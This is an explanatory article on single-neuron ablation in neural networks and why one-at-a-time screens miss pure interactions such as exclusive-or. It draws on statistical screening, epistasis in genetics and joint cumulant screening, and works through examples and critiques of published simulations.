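# Single-neuron ablation, marginal effects and interaction-only mechanisms in neural networks

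## What are marginal effects, interactions and ablations?

In single-neuron ablation, a researcher switches off one neuron in a trained neural network, reruns the network on the same input and measures how much the output changes. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. "Marginal effect" and "interaction" are older terms from statistics. A marginal effect is the association of one variable with an outcome, averaged over the values of all other variables. An interaction is the part of an outcome that depends on a combination of variables. Methods that score variables one at a time can miss variables that matter only in combination. Researchers usually search networks one neuron or attention head at a time, so their searches may have the same weakness.

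### The parts of a network

A neural network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers through a series of steps called layers. Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a score, the logit, to every token that could come next. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard layout. Each layer has an attention block, which carries information from one position in the text to another, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

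The attention block contains several attention heads working in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for test cases, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The MLP contains neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives into a single number. That number sets how strongly the neuron pushes the residual stream in one fixed direction. Models have far more neurons than heads. Meta's Llama-3-8B, a fairly small model by current standards, has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers, according to *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

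An activation is the value that some part of the network takes on a particular input, whereas the network's weights stay fixed after training. A component is any part that a researcher can switch off or replace separately, such as a neuron, a head or a learned feature (a recurring pattern in the activations that a second, smaller network has picked out). Researchers choose how to divide the network into components. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, count a whole layer or a single direction in the space of activations as a possible component.

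Many researchers moved from neurons to learned features because they believed that a network spreads each concept over many neurons, which would make any one neuron uninformative. Arora and colleagues dispute this for at least some behaviours. They looked for the smallest set of components that would keep Llama 3.1 8B matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. About 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the behaviour, roughly as few as with learned features. The sets were about a hundred times larger when they used the MLP's outputs as components instead of its neurons. So it is still reasonable to ablate single neurons, at least when studying simple grammar.

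### Ablation and its replacement values

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its activation with some other value, lets the rest of the network compute as usual, and compares the new output with the old one. Li and Janson write the effect as a difference in performance, P(model with the component ablated) − P(intact model). The single-ablation effect is the change in output when only one component is ablated. Components in later layers receive altered inputs and may well respond to them, so the effect includes all the resulting downstream changes.

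Three replacement values are common.

- Zero is the simplest. Its weakness is that zero need not mean "off". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls it an arbitrary value to the model, since there is no reason to expect a component to rest there. A head whose activations never come near zero in normal use will, at zero, send later layers something they never met in training.
- The mean is the component's average activation over some set of inputs. It removes whatever the component carried about the current input and keeps its usual level.
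- The third value is the component's activation on another input, which researchers call resample ablation or activation patching. The other input can be random, or the researcher can choose it to differ in one respect only.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends that, in most situations, a component's activations be replaced with those from a second, closely matched prompt rather than with zeros or means. For example, a model should complete the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations also reflect that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location, and zeroing a component could damage any of this. If the replacement comes from "The Louvre is in", only the landmark has changed, so the experiment picks out components that deal with the landmark. However, the result holds only for the contrast between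 those two prompts.

Li and Janson found that the measured effect of an ablation depends heavily on the replacement value. They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For comparison, they searched for the constant that does the least damage when it replaces a component's activation. For the median component, this constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. They attribute the excess damage to "spoofing", in which the replacement value passes misleading information to later layers as well as removing the original information. If they are right, most of the typical effect of zero ablation on this task comes from spoofing.

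An ablation can also go wrong by overwriting the wrong numbers. An attention block computes each head's result, then mixes the results together and adds them to the residual stream. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after the mixing, which removes part of every head's result instead of one head's whole result. Huang compared this with the correct version, which zeroes the slice before the mixing, on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists of most important heads shared no heads.

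### Screening

Statisticians faced the problem of too many candidates well before interpretability researchers did. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) describes the typical case from genetics, in which a laboratory measures the activity of 6,000 to 60,000 genes in each of fewer than 100 patients and wants to know which genes distinguish healthy patients from those with cancer. With more genes than patients, an ordinary regression on all the genes has no unique solution.

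The usual first step is screening, which means scoring each variable (or pair of variables) in a very large set with a statistic that is quick to compute, then keeping the top ones for closer study. In the simplest form, a gene's score depends only on that gene and the outcome.

Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, gave this a theoretical basis. Their procedure rescales every variable to mean zero and standard deviation one, computes its correlation with the outcome, ranks the variables by the absolute size of the correlation, and keeps the first d. For n observations, they suggest setting d to n − 1 or n/log n. With 100 patients, that would reduce 60,000 genes to 99 or about 22, and a slower, more careful method can then be applied to the remaining genes. The amount of computation grows only with the number of variables times the number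 of observations. "Independence" means that the procedure scores each variable by itself. "Sure" refers to a theorem that, under certain conditions, the probability of keeping every important variable approaches one as the sample grows.

### Marginal effect and pair interaction

The standard example of a variable that such a screen would discard is an input to exclusive-or, a function that returns 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree.

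| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the four rows are equally common. The output then averages (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2 when the first input is 1, and (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2 when it is 0. The marginal effect of the first input is the difference between these averages, which is zero. The marginal effect of the second input is also zero. Knowing just one input therefore doesn't help predict the output, even though the two inputs together determine it.

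The pair interaction captures what the marginal effects leave out. It is the output with both components, minus the output with only the first, minus the output with only the second, plus the output with neither:

pair interaction = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

For exclusive-or, this comes to 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. The negative sign means the two inputs together give less than the sum of their separate contributions. If the output were the sum of the inputs, the formula would give 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which means no interaction. In a network, an input of 1 stands for an intact component and an input of 0 for an ablated one.

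A screen can still detect a variable that interacts with another, because the variable may also have a marginal effect. For example, a function that gives 1 only when both inputs are 1 has a pair interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, but each input also has a marginal effect of one half, so a correlation screen with enough data would keep both. Exclusive-or is a pure interaction, the special case in which the marginal effects are zero and only the interaction remains.

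The exclusive-or example also works with continuous inputs. Guyon and Elisseeff drew four clouds of points around the corners of a square and labelled them by the exclusive-or rule. The two classes overlap completely along either axis alone, but they are easy to separate in the plane, although not with a straight line. They conclude that "two variables that are useless by themselves can be useful together."

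The size of an interaction depends on how the researcher measures the network's output. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that most patching effects add up when the measure is a difference between logits. Probabilities depend on logits exponentially, so two components whose effects add in logits will generally show an interaction in probabilities.

### Why researchers test components one at a time

Heimersheim and Nanda report that researchers exploring a network typically patch components one at a time, in a sweep over the whole model, and patch many together only later, to check a hypothesis. Huang's study includes a small sweep of this kind, using the task of continuing a repeated list of four words. Each head's score was the average fall in the log-probability of the right word after ablation. The ranking of the 144 heads was very stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves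 of the examples. Sweeps over heads go back at least to 2019, when Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of Google's BERT model. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts that most of those heads contributed little.

Researchers ablate neurons one at a time mostly because testing combinations takes too many runs. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) points out that exact measurement takes a separate run for every component on every prompt, so a network with a million neurons needs a million runs per prompt. The same network has about half a trillion pairs of neurons (1,000,000 × 999,999 / 2) and about 170 quadrillion triples. Each pair needs one new run, with both neurons ablated, because the intact run and the single ablations supply the other three terms of the formula. At a hundred runs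 a second, the single ablations would take under three hours and the pairs about 158 years.

| Components | Singles | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of GPT-2 small | 144 | 10,296 |
| Neurons of Llama-3-8B | 458,752 | about 105 billion |
| A round million neurons | 1,000,000 | about 500 billion |

Testing pairs of heads in the small model in the first row takes ten thousand runs, which can easily be done in an afternoon. Compute is therefore a poor reason never to test them, though it is a very good reason not to test pairs of neurons.

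In the largest models, even testing neurons one at a time takes too much compute. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count a neuron separately at each position in the text because its activation differs between positions. By that count, Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt. The paper instead uses attribution patching, which estimates every single-component effect at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass computes the slope of the output with respect to each activation. The estimate multiplies that slope by the change in activation, so it assumes the output changes linearly with the activation. Researchers then verify the components with the largest estimates by actually patching them.

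Statisticians would call this a screen. It gives each component a score that takes little compute, ranks the components, and examines the top ones more closely. Later refinements follow the same steps. Zhang and colleagues use a few exact measurements to correct the estimates, which cuts the error on single prompts by up to 26% with the same amount of compute, but they still estimate the effect of one component in isolation.

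Some current work ablates neurons in groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, spread over six layers, that together make the model favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Those layers hold 86,016 neurons, which form roughly 6 × 10²⁶ possible groups of six, too many to test. Shilov and colleagues therefore score each neuron on each of ten million prompts with a slope-based estimate, keep the top five per layer, and look for neurons that repeatedly appear in the top lists together. They ablate the neurons jointly, but a neuron enters the search only if its individual score is high on some prompt.

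### Observing and intervening

A correlation screen gives both inputs of exclusive-or a score of zero and discards them. A sweep of single ablations looks similar, with one score per candidate and a cut-off, so one might suspect that it would discard them too.

However, a correlation screen only observes the system, while an ablation intervenes on it. The screen uses a table of observations in which all the variables vary as they happen to, so the score of one variable averages over whatever the others were doing. In an ablation, the researcher sets one component to a chosen value and runs the network again, with the other components free to compute as before. Huang sets out a ladder of causal claims that starts with correlation, goes on to decodability (whether a probe, a simple classifier, can read a property from the activations) and then reaches the effect of an intervention. A higher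 rung supports a stronger claim about a component the researcher has already found, but a procedure on a higher rung doesn't necessarily find more components.

Li and Janson regard the importance of a component as closely related to the importance of a variable, which statisticians have long studied. But they note that results from statistics may not carry over easily, because the values of a network's internal components are often deterministic functions of one another.

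It is not yet clear whether single ablation misses exclusive-or, as correlation does, or misses something else. The answer depends on the algebra of what a single ablation measures. It is also unclear whether a screen based on joint cumulants, which extend covariance to three or more variables, could find the components that one-at-a-time tests miss.

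## Why does ranking variables by marginal effect miss pure interactions?

Sure independence screening, which ranks variables by their correlation with the outcome, comes with a guarantee that holds only under certain conditions. Fan and Lv start from a linear model, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of the variables plus noise:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ + noise

A variable is important if its weight β is not zero. The probability that the screen drops an important variable falls towards zero very quickly as the sample grows, even when there are vastly more variables than observations. This guarantee covers only omissions, so the screen may still keep many useless variables.

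One condition is that each important variable's covariance with the outcome, divided by that variable's weight, stays above a fixed positive number. Fan and Lv acknowledge that this rules out a variable that matters jointly with others but has no correlation with the outcome by itself. *Consistent Estimation of Generalized Linear Models with High Dimensional Predictors* calls the requirement "partial faithfulness" and describes it as not always realistic.

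### Cancellation and exclusive-or

Even in a linear model, a variable can break this condition if the effects of variables correlated with it cancel its own. Fan and Lv simulated an outcome equal to 5X₁ + 5X₂ + 5X₃ − 10.6X₄ plus noise, where X₄ had a correlation of 0.71 with each of the other variables. When X₄ rises, the first three tend to rise too and on average add as much as X₄ subtracts, so X₄ has zero correlation with the outcome. With 1,000 candidate variables and up to 70 observations, the screen never kept all four important variables in 200 simulated datasets.

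An iterative version of the screen succeeded every time. It fits a model to the first variables selected, subtracts that model's predictions from the outcome, and correlates the remaining variables with the residuals. Once the model accounts for X₁, X₂ and X₃, the effect of X₄ shows up in these correlations.

Iteration does not help with exclusive-or. If the two inputs are independent fair coin flips, neither is correlated with the output, so the best linear prediction is the constant 1/2. Subtracting that constant leaves a residual that is still uncorrelated with each input. The guarantee also doesn't apply here, because exclusive-or is not a linear function of its inputs.

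Replacing correlation with a more sophisticated single-variable score does not help. Each exclusive-or input is, on its own, statistically independent of the output, so no statistic computed from only that input and the output can distinguish it from an irrelevant coin flip, however many observations there are. If a screen keeps 99 of 60,000 variables, and all variables except the exclusive-or inputs are irrelevant coin flips, each exclusive-or input has about a 1 in 600 chance of being kept.

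### Parity of more than two variables

Exclusive-or is the two-variable case of parity, a function that returns 1 when an odd number of its k inputs are 1. Suppose the inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a researcher knows all but one of them. The remaining input determines whether the number of 1s is odd or even, so the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true if the researcher knows fewer inputs, so only the full set of k inputs gives any information about the output.

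A search over all pairs would find exclusive-or but miss parity of three variables, and a search over all triples would miss parity of four. 60,000 genes form 1.8 billion pairs and 36 trillion triples.

Some interactions without marginal effects are easier to find than parity. Geneticists call an interaction between loci, which are positions in the genome, epistasis. *GAMETES*, a paper on simulating such interactions, calls epistasis "pure" if none of the loci has an effect by itself, and "strict" if no smaller group of them predicts the outcome. Parity meets both conditions, but *An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* uses models with three and four loci that have two-locus effects and no single-locus effects, so a search over pairs could find them.

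Parity's zero marginal effects also depend on the inputs being fair coin flips. If each input is 1 only 40% of the time, the output of exclusive-or is 1 in 60% of cases when the first input is 1, and in 40% when it is 0. This marginal effect of 0.2 is detectable with a few hundred observations. Each extra input multiplies the effect by another 0.2, so for parity of five variables it is 0.0016, which is only about one standard error with 400,000 observations. More data helps in this case, but the amount needed soon becomes impractical for larger groups.

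### The heredity assumption

A regression could include the interactions from the start. With p variables, their squares and all their pairwise products, the table has (p² + 3p)/2 columns (Hao and Zhang, 2014, *Interaction Screening for Ultrahigh-Dimensional Data*). For 60,000 genes, that is about 1.8 billion columns.

Many methods narrow the search for interactions by assuming heredity. *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2016) defines two versions of this assumption. Under strong heredity, an interaction can enter the model only if both of its variables have important main effects, meaning non-zero weights of their own. Under weak heredity, at least one of the variables must have an important main effect. *High-Dimensional Interactions Detection with Sparse Principal Hessian Matrix* (Tang, Fang and Dong, 2019) connects heredity to the "marginality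 principle" that Nelder proposed in 1977.

Hao and Zhang's iFOR procedures use forward selection, which builds a model by repeatedly adding the term that most improves the fit. They adopt heredity by considering a product of two variables only after selecting both variables for their main effects. With twenty main effects selected, there are 190 products to test instead of 1.8 billion. Hao and Zhang describe computational feasibility as a top concern in practice, so heredity is at least partly a way to save computation and not just a belief about how the world works.

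The cost is that these methods lose pure interactions. Kong, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Pursuit in High-Dimensional Multi-Response Regression via Distance Correlation*, show why with a short calculation. If the variables are independent and have mean zero, the average outcome for a given value of Xⱼ is

E(Y | Xⱼ) = α + βⱼXⱼ

where α is a constant. The interactions drop out because each one multiplies Xⱼ by a partner whose average is zero. If βⱼ is also zero, the first stage finds nothing, and the second stage never tests any product containing Xⱼ. Tang and colleagues add that the same thing can happen when a main effect exists but is weak compared with the noise. The first stage may miss it, and the interaction is then lost as well.

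A method can behave as if heredity held even if nobody assumed it. Cordell (2009) points out in *Detecting gene-gene interactions that underlie human diseases* that a decision tree can miss pure interactions, because it splits the data on one variable at a time and chooses its first split by main effect. Random forests, which combine many randomised trees, can have the same weakness. In the simulations in *SNPInterForest*, an ordinary random forest failed to identify genetic variants that acted only through an interaction. A modified forest that considered several variants together at each split did much better.

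Newer methods, including that of Fan and colleagues, drop heredity and screen with higher-order statistics, which are close relatives of joint cumulants.

### How the coding of variables changes main effects

Whether heredity holds can depend on how a researcher codes the variables. Consider Y = X₁ × X₂, which has no main-effect term. Suppose both variables are fair and take the values 0 and 1. The product is 1 in one case out of four, so the covariance of X₁ with Y is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/4) = 1/8. Dividing by the standard deviations, 0.5 and 0.433, gives a correlation of 0.58.

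Now suppose the variables take the values −1 and +1 instead. Their product Y is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, which is exclusive-or with the outputs relabelled. Each variable has zero correlation with Y because it multiplies a partner that averages zero, so its effect on Y also averages zero. In the 0/1 case, the partner averages one half, which gives each variable a nonzero average effect.

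So the same formula describes two different functions. The table shows both functions in both codings, where Z is −1 when X is 0 and +1 when X is 1.

| Function | Formula in 0/1 coding | Formula in −1/+1 coding | Correlation of each input with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if both inputs are "on" | X₁X₂ | ¼ + ¼Z₁ + ¼Z₂ + ¼Z₁Z₂ | 0.58 |
| 1 if the inputs differ | X₁ + X₂ − 2X₁X₂ | ½ − ½Z₁Z₂ | 0 |

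In 0/1 coding, the first function has large marginal effects but no main effects in its formula, while exclusive-or has main effects in its formula but no marginal effects. Main effects in the formula are therefore different from marginal effects, and a correlation screen depends only on marginal effects. Recoding a variable from 0/1 to −1/+1 changes a function's formula but doesn't change any of the correlations.

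Adding a constant c to X₂ turns X₁X₂ into X₁X₂ + cX₁, which creates a main effect of X₁ and leaves the interaction unchanged. *Penalized Interaction Estimation for Ultrahigh Dimensional Quadratic Regression* (2019) makes this point for quadratic models in general, and warns that methods that rely on heredity or search for main effects first may lead to quite different conclusions after such a shift.

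One argument for heredity is that when two variables are independent and interact only through their product, the marginal effect of one is zero at exactly one average value of the other. At any other average, the variable has a marginal effect, though it may be too small to detect.

### Pure epistasis in genetics

A genome-wide association study usually tests each genetic variant separately for a link with a disease or trait. In *A perspective on epistasis*, Culverhouse, Suarez and colleagues (2002) studied disease models with two, three and four loci in which no single locus has any effect. They concluded that association tests have no power on these models if they examine the loci one at a time.

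*An omnibus permutation test on ensembles of two-locus analyses* gives an example with two loci. The gene versions are A and a at one locus and B and b at the other, and everyone carries two copies at each locus. The table shows the risk of disease for each combination, where K is the share of the whole population with the disease.

| | BB | Bb | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0 | 0 | 4K |
| Aa | 0 | 2K | 0 |
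| aa | 4K | 0 | 0 |

If both versions are equally common at each locus, a quarter of people are BB, half are Bb and a quarter are bb. People with AA have an average risk of ¼ × 4K = K. For Aa the average is ½ × 2K = K, and for aa it is also K. The same is true of the other locus, so neither locus predicts the disease by itself. Yet the risk for particular combinations ranges from zero to four times the average.

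As with parity, a small change can upset this balance. If B falls from 50% to 40% of the copies in the population, the average risk becomes 1.44K for AA and 0.64K for aa. A single-locus test could then detect the first gene, even though the biology is the same.

Culverhouse and colleagues also found that some kinds of study could still detect such loci. Under their models, siblings who both have the disease share more gene versions at these loci than chance would predict. Linkage studies look for this sharing within families, so they could find the right regions of the genome.

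Pure epistasis is possible, but Cordell considered it unclear how often it occurs, partly because many models with an interaction term and no main-effect terms still produce marginal effects, as X₁X₂ does in 0/1 coding. A two-stage search can miss interactions, as Cordell's analysis of Crohn's disease data shows. It kept 89,294 variants that passed a lenient single-locus test (a p-value of at most 0.2) and then tested pairs of them, which took 14 days on one machine. The search missed an interaction that Emily and colleagues had already reported in the same data, with a p-value of 10⁻⁹, because neither of the two variants passed the first stage. Emily and colleagues had used knowledge of biological networks to choose which pairs to test. The strongest signal in Cordell's search involved a variant with poor-quality measurements and was probably a false positive.

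False positives make the evidence for pure epistasis hard to judge. Fan and colleagues cite a 2001 paper by Ritchie and others as a real example of pure interactions. That paper introduced multifactor dimensionality reduction, a search method, and Cordell wrote in 2009 that it was unclear whether anyone had replicated the method's findings in larger samples. *Beneath the surface of the sum*, a post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, recounts that in 2014 Hemani and colleagues reported many interactions affecting gene activity. Most turned out to be statistical artefacts, and the paper was retracted.

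According to the post, searches for epistasis in humans find almost nothing. Jabalameli and colleagues (2025) found no interactions affecting height among about 1,000 common variants in 3.6 million people. Fu and colleagues (2023) tested individual variants for interactions with the rest of the genome taken together and found fewer than one significant interaction per trait.

Genes may still interact. In the post's simulations, a trait was the product of effects at two loci, and a purely additive model captured 80% of the genetic variation when the variants had a frequency of 50%, but only 17% when they had a frequency of 5%. Interactions between rare variants could therefore be substantial and still go unnoticed, and according to the post, current studies are too small to test for them directly.

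Other geneticists think epistasis matters more. *Leveraging the genetic correlation between traits improves the detection of epistasis* describes it as pervasive in many model organisms but notes that the debate about humans is unresolved. *Interaction models matter* found that some loci with main effects in rats interacted with loci that had none. Such pairs satisfy weak heredity but not strong heredity. They are not pure interactions, because one locus has a main effect, but a search restricted to loci with main effects would still miss them.

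Pure interactions between common human variants are probably rare, since most interactions produce some marginal effect and searches have found little. But the height study is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests, because it tested only variants already known to be associated with height, which excludes any variant that acts purely through interactions.

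## How does a cumulant screen find interacting pairs, and when does it fail?

A screen can find exclusive-or if its score uses both inputs and the output together. The simplest score of this kind is the third joint cumulant. Covariance is the average product of two variables after subtracting each one's mean, and the third joint cumulant is the same calculation with three variables:

κ₃(Y, X₁, X₂) = E[(Y − EY)(X₁ − EX₁)(X₂ − EX₂)]

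Here E stands for an average over the population. The cumulant is zero if any one of the three variables is independent of the other two taken together. Reese, Dai and Fu (2018), in *Strong Sure Screening of Ultra-high Dimensional Data with Interaction Effects*, turn it into a score by dividing its absolute value by the three standard deviations:

R = |κ₃(Y, X₁, X₂)| / (σ_Y σ₁ σ₂)

They call the method Joint Cumulant Interaction Screening, or JCIS.

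### The score on exclusive-or

In fair exclusive-or, both inputs and the output have a mean of 1/2, so every deviation from the mean is either +1/2 or −1/2.

| X₁ | X₂ | Y | Deviations of X₁, X₂ and Y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −½, −½, −½ | −1/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −½, +½, +½ | −1/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +½, −½, +½ | −1/8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +½, +½, −½ | −1/8 |

The product is the same in every row, so κ₃ is −1/8. The three standard deviations are each 1/2, so their product is 1/8 and R = 1. Each input still has zero correlation with the output. If an unrelated coin flip replaces X₂, R falls to 0.

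The cumulant is closely related to the pair interaction, f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0). When X₁ and X₂ are independent and take the values 0 and 1,

κ₃ = Var(X₁) × Var(X₂) × pair interaction

where each f is the average output for that combination of inputs. Exclusive-or has a pair interaction of −2, and ¼ × ¼ × (−2) is −1/8 again. For independent binary inputs, then, R is zero exactly when the average pair interaction is zero. Main effects don't change the cumulant, although they make Y more variable and so reduce R.

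### The procedure and its guarantees

JCIS estimates R for all p(p − 1)/2 pairs of variables, ranks the pairs and keeps those above a cut-off. Reese and colleagues let the user choose the cut-off. JCIS never tests variables one at a time, so it doesn't need the heredity assumption.

They prove two theorems about what happens as the number of observations grows. Both require that the standard deviations stay between two fixed positive limits, that R is finite for every pair, and that every relevant pair has a cumulant that is not too close to zero. The first theorem shows that, under these conditions, some cut-off keeps every relevant pair with probability approaching one. The second adds the condition that R = 0 for every irrelevant pair, and shows that the probability of keeping exactly the relevant pairs then also approaches one.

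The condition on relevant pairs is similar to Fan and Lv's condition on covariances. It excludes by assumption any interaction that the score can't detect. The 2018 paper states it awkwardly, requiring the product of the three deviations to have the same sign for every combination of values. Exclusive-or meets this requirement, as the table shows, but the function that is 1 only when both inputs are 1 does not, although the paper's first simulation uses it. *Epistasis Detection via the Joint Cumulant* (Reese, Fu and colleagues, 2021) instead puts a lower limit on the cumulant itself, which is clearer and less restrictive.

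### Results in simulations

In that first simulation, Reese and colleagues generated 200 observations of 1,000 variables, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and set Y = X₁ × X₂. JCIS ranked the true pair first among the 499,500 pairs in all 100 runs. An extension of Pearson's chi-squared test to pairs gave the true pair a mean rank of 2,104.5 and a median of 1,306.

Reese and colleagues present this as a model without marginal effects, but in 0/1 coding each input has a 0.58 correlation with the product. With 200 observations, the correlation between two unrelated variables is typically about 0.07 in size, so an ordinary correlation screen would easily have found X₁ and X₂. The simulation therefore doesn't test whether JCIS can find pure interactions.

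The rival method's poor result is also puzzling. A standard chi-squared test that treats the pair as one four-level variable would give (X₁, X₂) the highest possible score, because the four levels completely determine Y. The rival's statistic, or the code for it, must differ from this test, so the result is weak evidence against chi-squared tests in general.

The 2021 paper includes better tests. For continuous data, it compares its method with iFORM, one of Hao and Zhang's forward-selection procedures. The table shows how often each method placed all the true pairs among its top five, with 100 simulated datasets per row.

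| Outcome | Observations | Variables | JCIS | iFORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁X₂ + X₃X₄, all variables independent | 200 | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| X₁X₂ + X₃X₄ + X₅X₆, correlated within pairs | 100 | 500 | 68% | 4% |
| Four main effects plus 3X₁X₃ + 3X₆X₁₀ | 100 | 500 | 84% | 9% |

The variables in these simulations are normally distributed with mean zero. In the first row, no variable is correlated with the outcome, and each true pair has an R of 0.71. This row therefore tests whether a method can find interactions without marginal effects. JCIS finds them easily, while iFORM fails, as expected, because it assumes heredity.

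In the second row, the correlations within the three pairs were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and JCIS found the pairs in 78%, 89% and 96% of datasets. Reese and colleagues attribute the improvement to the information that correlated variables share. Another reason is that more strongly correlated pairs produce a larger signal, since the cumulant of a pair of standard normal variables with correlation ρ is 1 + ρ².

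### Interactions with a score of zero

Some strong interactions have a third cumulant of zero, such as the parity of three fair inputs, Y = X₁X₂X₃, where each input is −1 or +1. For the pair (X₁, X₂), the cumulant is the average of X₁X₂X₃ × X₁X₂. Because X₁² and X₂² are always 1, this equals the average of X₃, which is zero. The cumulants for the other two pairs are zero for the same reason. No other pairwise score would detect the interaction either, because each pair of inputs is independent of the output.

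A pair can also determine the outcome completely and still score zero. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent standard normal variables and

Y = (X₁² − 1)(X₂² − 1)

If both inputs are 0, Y is 1. If one is 0 and the other is 2, Y is −3, and if both are 2, Y is 9. The effect of each input therefore depends on the other. But when X₁ changes sign, Y stays the same and X₁X₂ changes sign, so positive and negative terms cancel and the cumulant is exactly zero. Each input also has zero correlation with Y.

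The cumulant detects only the part of an interaction that resembles the product of the two centred variables. This limitation doesn't affect binary variables, because every function of a binary variable is linear. But a continuous variable can affect the outcome through its square, its absolute value or a more complicated function. In this example, replacing the inputs with their squares raises R from 0 to 1. A researcher who doesn't know which transformation to use would have to screen several, and each one adds more scores and therefore more false positives.

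### High scores without an interaction

A purely additive outcome can also produce a high score. Let S, A and B be three independent waiting times, each exponentially distributed with mean 1, so that most are short and a few are long. Define

X₁ = S + A, X₂ = S + B, Y = X₁ + X₂

The outcome is just the sum of the two variables. When S is very large, X₁, X₂ and Y are all far above their means, and the product of their deviations is large and positive. Waiting times can't be equally far below their means, so nothing offsets these cases. The cumulant is 4 and R is 4/√(2 × 2 × 6), or 0.82, which is higher than the 0.58 of the true pair in the first JCIS simulation.

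This requires both skew and correlation. If the two variables are independent or jointly normal, an additive outcome gives a cumulant of zero. R can also exceed 1, unlike a correlation. For example, if X₁, X₂ and Y are all the same variable, which equals 1 in 10% of cases and 0 otherwise, R is 2.67.

One of the simulations by Reese and colleagues contains irrelevant pairs of this kind. It first generates a binary outcome, then four pairs of binary variables whose probabilities depend on that outcome. The paper gives the share of outcomes equal to 1 as 75% and reports mean ranks between 2.01 and 4.65 for the four true pairs, close to the best possible. Anzarmou, Mkhadri and Oualkacha (2020), in *The Kendall Interaction Filter for Variable Interaction Screening*, reused the design with 500 variables instead of 1,000. They found that JCIS selected all four pairs every time when 30% of outcomes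 were 1, but failed when the share was 50% or 70%.

The probabilities in the 2021 paper determine the true values of R. The pair (X₁, X₇) in the table is irrelevant by design, because the two variables are independent given the outcome.

| Share of outcomes equal to 1 | R for the true pair (X₁, X₂) | R for the irrelevant pair (X₁, X₇) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0 |
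| 70% | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 75% | 0.30 | 0.55 |

With 200 observations and half a million pairs, the highest chance score is about 0.35. JCIS should therefore succeed at 25% or 30% and fail at the other three shares. This matches what Anzarmou and colleagues found at the three shares they tried. Reese and colleagues' good results fit a share of 25%, so they probably swapped the two classes in the code or the description. At 75%, the irrelevant pair scores nearly twice as high as the true one, and more data would not help. The condition that irrelevant pairs have R = 0 is easy to violate.

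### Results on genetic data

Reese and colleagues applied the method to a study of polycystic ovary syndrome with 1,043 patients and 3,056 controls. After they removed variants that largely duplicated others, 234,754 genetic variants remained, which form 27,554,602,881 pairs.

The search was a computational success. The estimated running time of the original code was almost 90 years. Moving the repeated calculations out of the loop and rewriting the program in C++ cut the time per pair to 3.6 microseconds, and the whole search took four hours on nine processor cores.

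The findings are much less convincing. In all of the top ten pairs, both variants lie on the same chromosome, compared with about one in twenty random pairs. Variants on the same chromosome are often correlated, because people inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, and correlation is one of the two things that together produce a false positive.

The scores are also too high. When an outcome has two classes, R is the difference between patients and controls in the average product of the two standardised variants, multiplied by √(π(1 − π)), where π is the share of patients. The square root here is 0.436 and the top pair has an R of 0.828, so the difference must be 1.90. If the variants are about equally variable in both groups, their correlation would have to be about 0.95 in one group and −0.95 in the other.

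Such a reversal has no obvious biological cause, but an error in the data could produce it, for example if the labels of a variant's two versions were swapped in the patients' records. If the two versions were about equally common, this error would leave almost no main effect, and Reese and colleagues found almost none among the variants in their top results.

They also searched the variants in the 96 highest-scoring pairs for larger combinations. The best set of four variants separated patients from controls with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in the two groups) of 88% in cross-validation. However, they had already used all the subjects to choose the 96 pairs, so the accuracy is inflated. Three of the genes they found have known links to ovarian disease or infertility, but this is modest support because many genes have some such link. Replication in a separate group of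 patients would be far more informative.

### Speed and heavy tails

JCIS multiplies three deviations together, so a few extreme observations can dominate the score. In a sample of 200, one observation that lies five standard deviations from the mean on all three variables adds 125/200, or about 0.63, to the sum used to calculate R.

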